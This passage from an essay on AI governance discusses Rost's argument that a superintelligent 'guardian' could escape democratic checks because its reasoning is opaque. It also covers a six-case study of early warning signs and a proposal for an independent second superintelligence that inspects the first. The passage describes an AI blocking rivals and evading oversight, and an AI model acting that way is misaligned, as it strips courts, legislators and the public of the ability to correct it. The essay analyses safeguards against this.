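Rost's conclusion depends on the AI's reasoning being beyond human understanding. If that reasoning is merely hidden, better tools for examining AI systems might solve the problem. He considers only one AI, and accepts that several with different objectives could check one another. His criteria come from democratic theory, so a critic could say that a superintelligence is bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria.

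A companion study, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), looks for early signs of the problem in six cases, from sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Legitimacy and people's ability to contest decisions were under strain more consistently than the power to correct the system. But Rost rated the cases alone and acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The companies' commitments, for example, are voluntary because the companies designed them that way, not because of how capable their models are.

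Rost is writing about checks on an AI, but the same failure could protect the AI's overseers. Courts, journalists and legislators would judge the council mainly by how well it handled the guardian. If they could not evaluate the guardian, they could not tell whether the council was being careful, or whether an emergency it claimed was real or an excuse.

### Access to comparable AI

Whether AI entrenches overseers or exposes them therefore depends mostly on whether outsiders have AI of comparable ability. Critics with such AI could check the council's claims, answer its arguments and examine the guardian for themselves. If the council alone had it, better AI would increase the incumbents' advantage in all three tasks.

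A guardian makes that condition unusually hard to meet, because one of its tasks is to stop anyone from building its equal. 80,000 Hours suggests that when it is unsafe to share the best systems widely, several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, should have access to them. For a guardian, that might mean a second superintelligence that answers to a court or legislature and can inspect the first but not act in the world. The second system's makers would have to build it separately, since a copy might share the guardian's faults. It would also need its own computers and evidence, and the council must not be able to switch it off.
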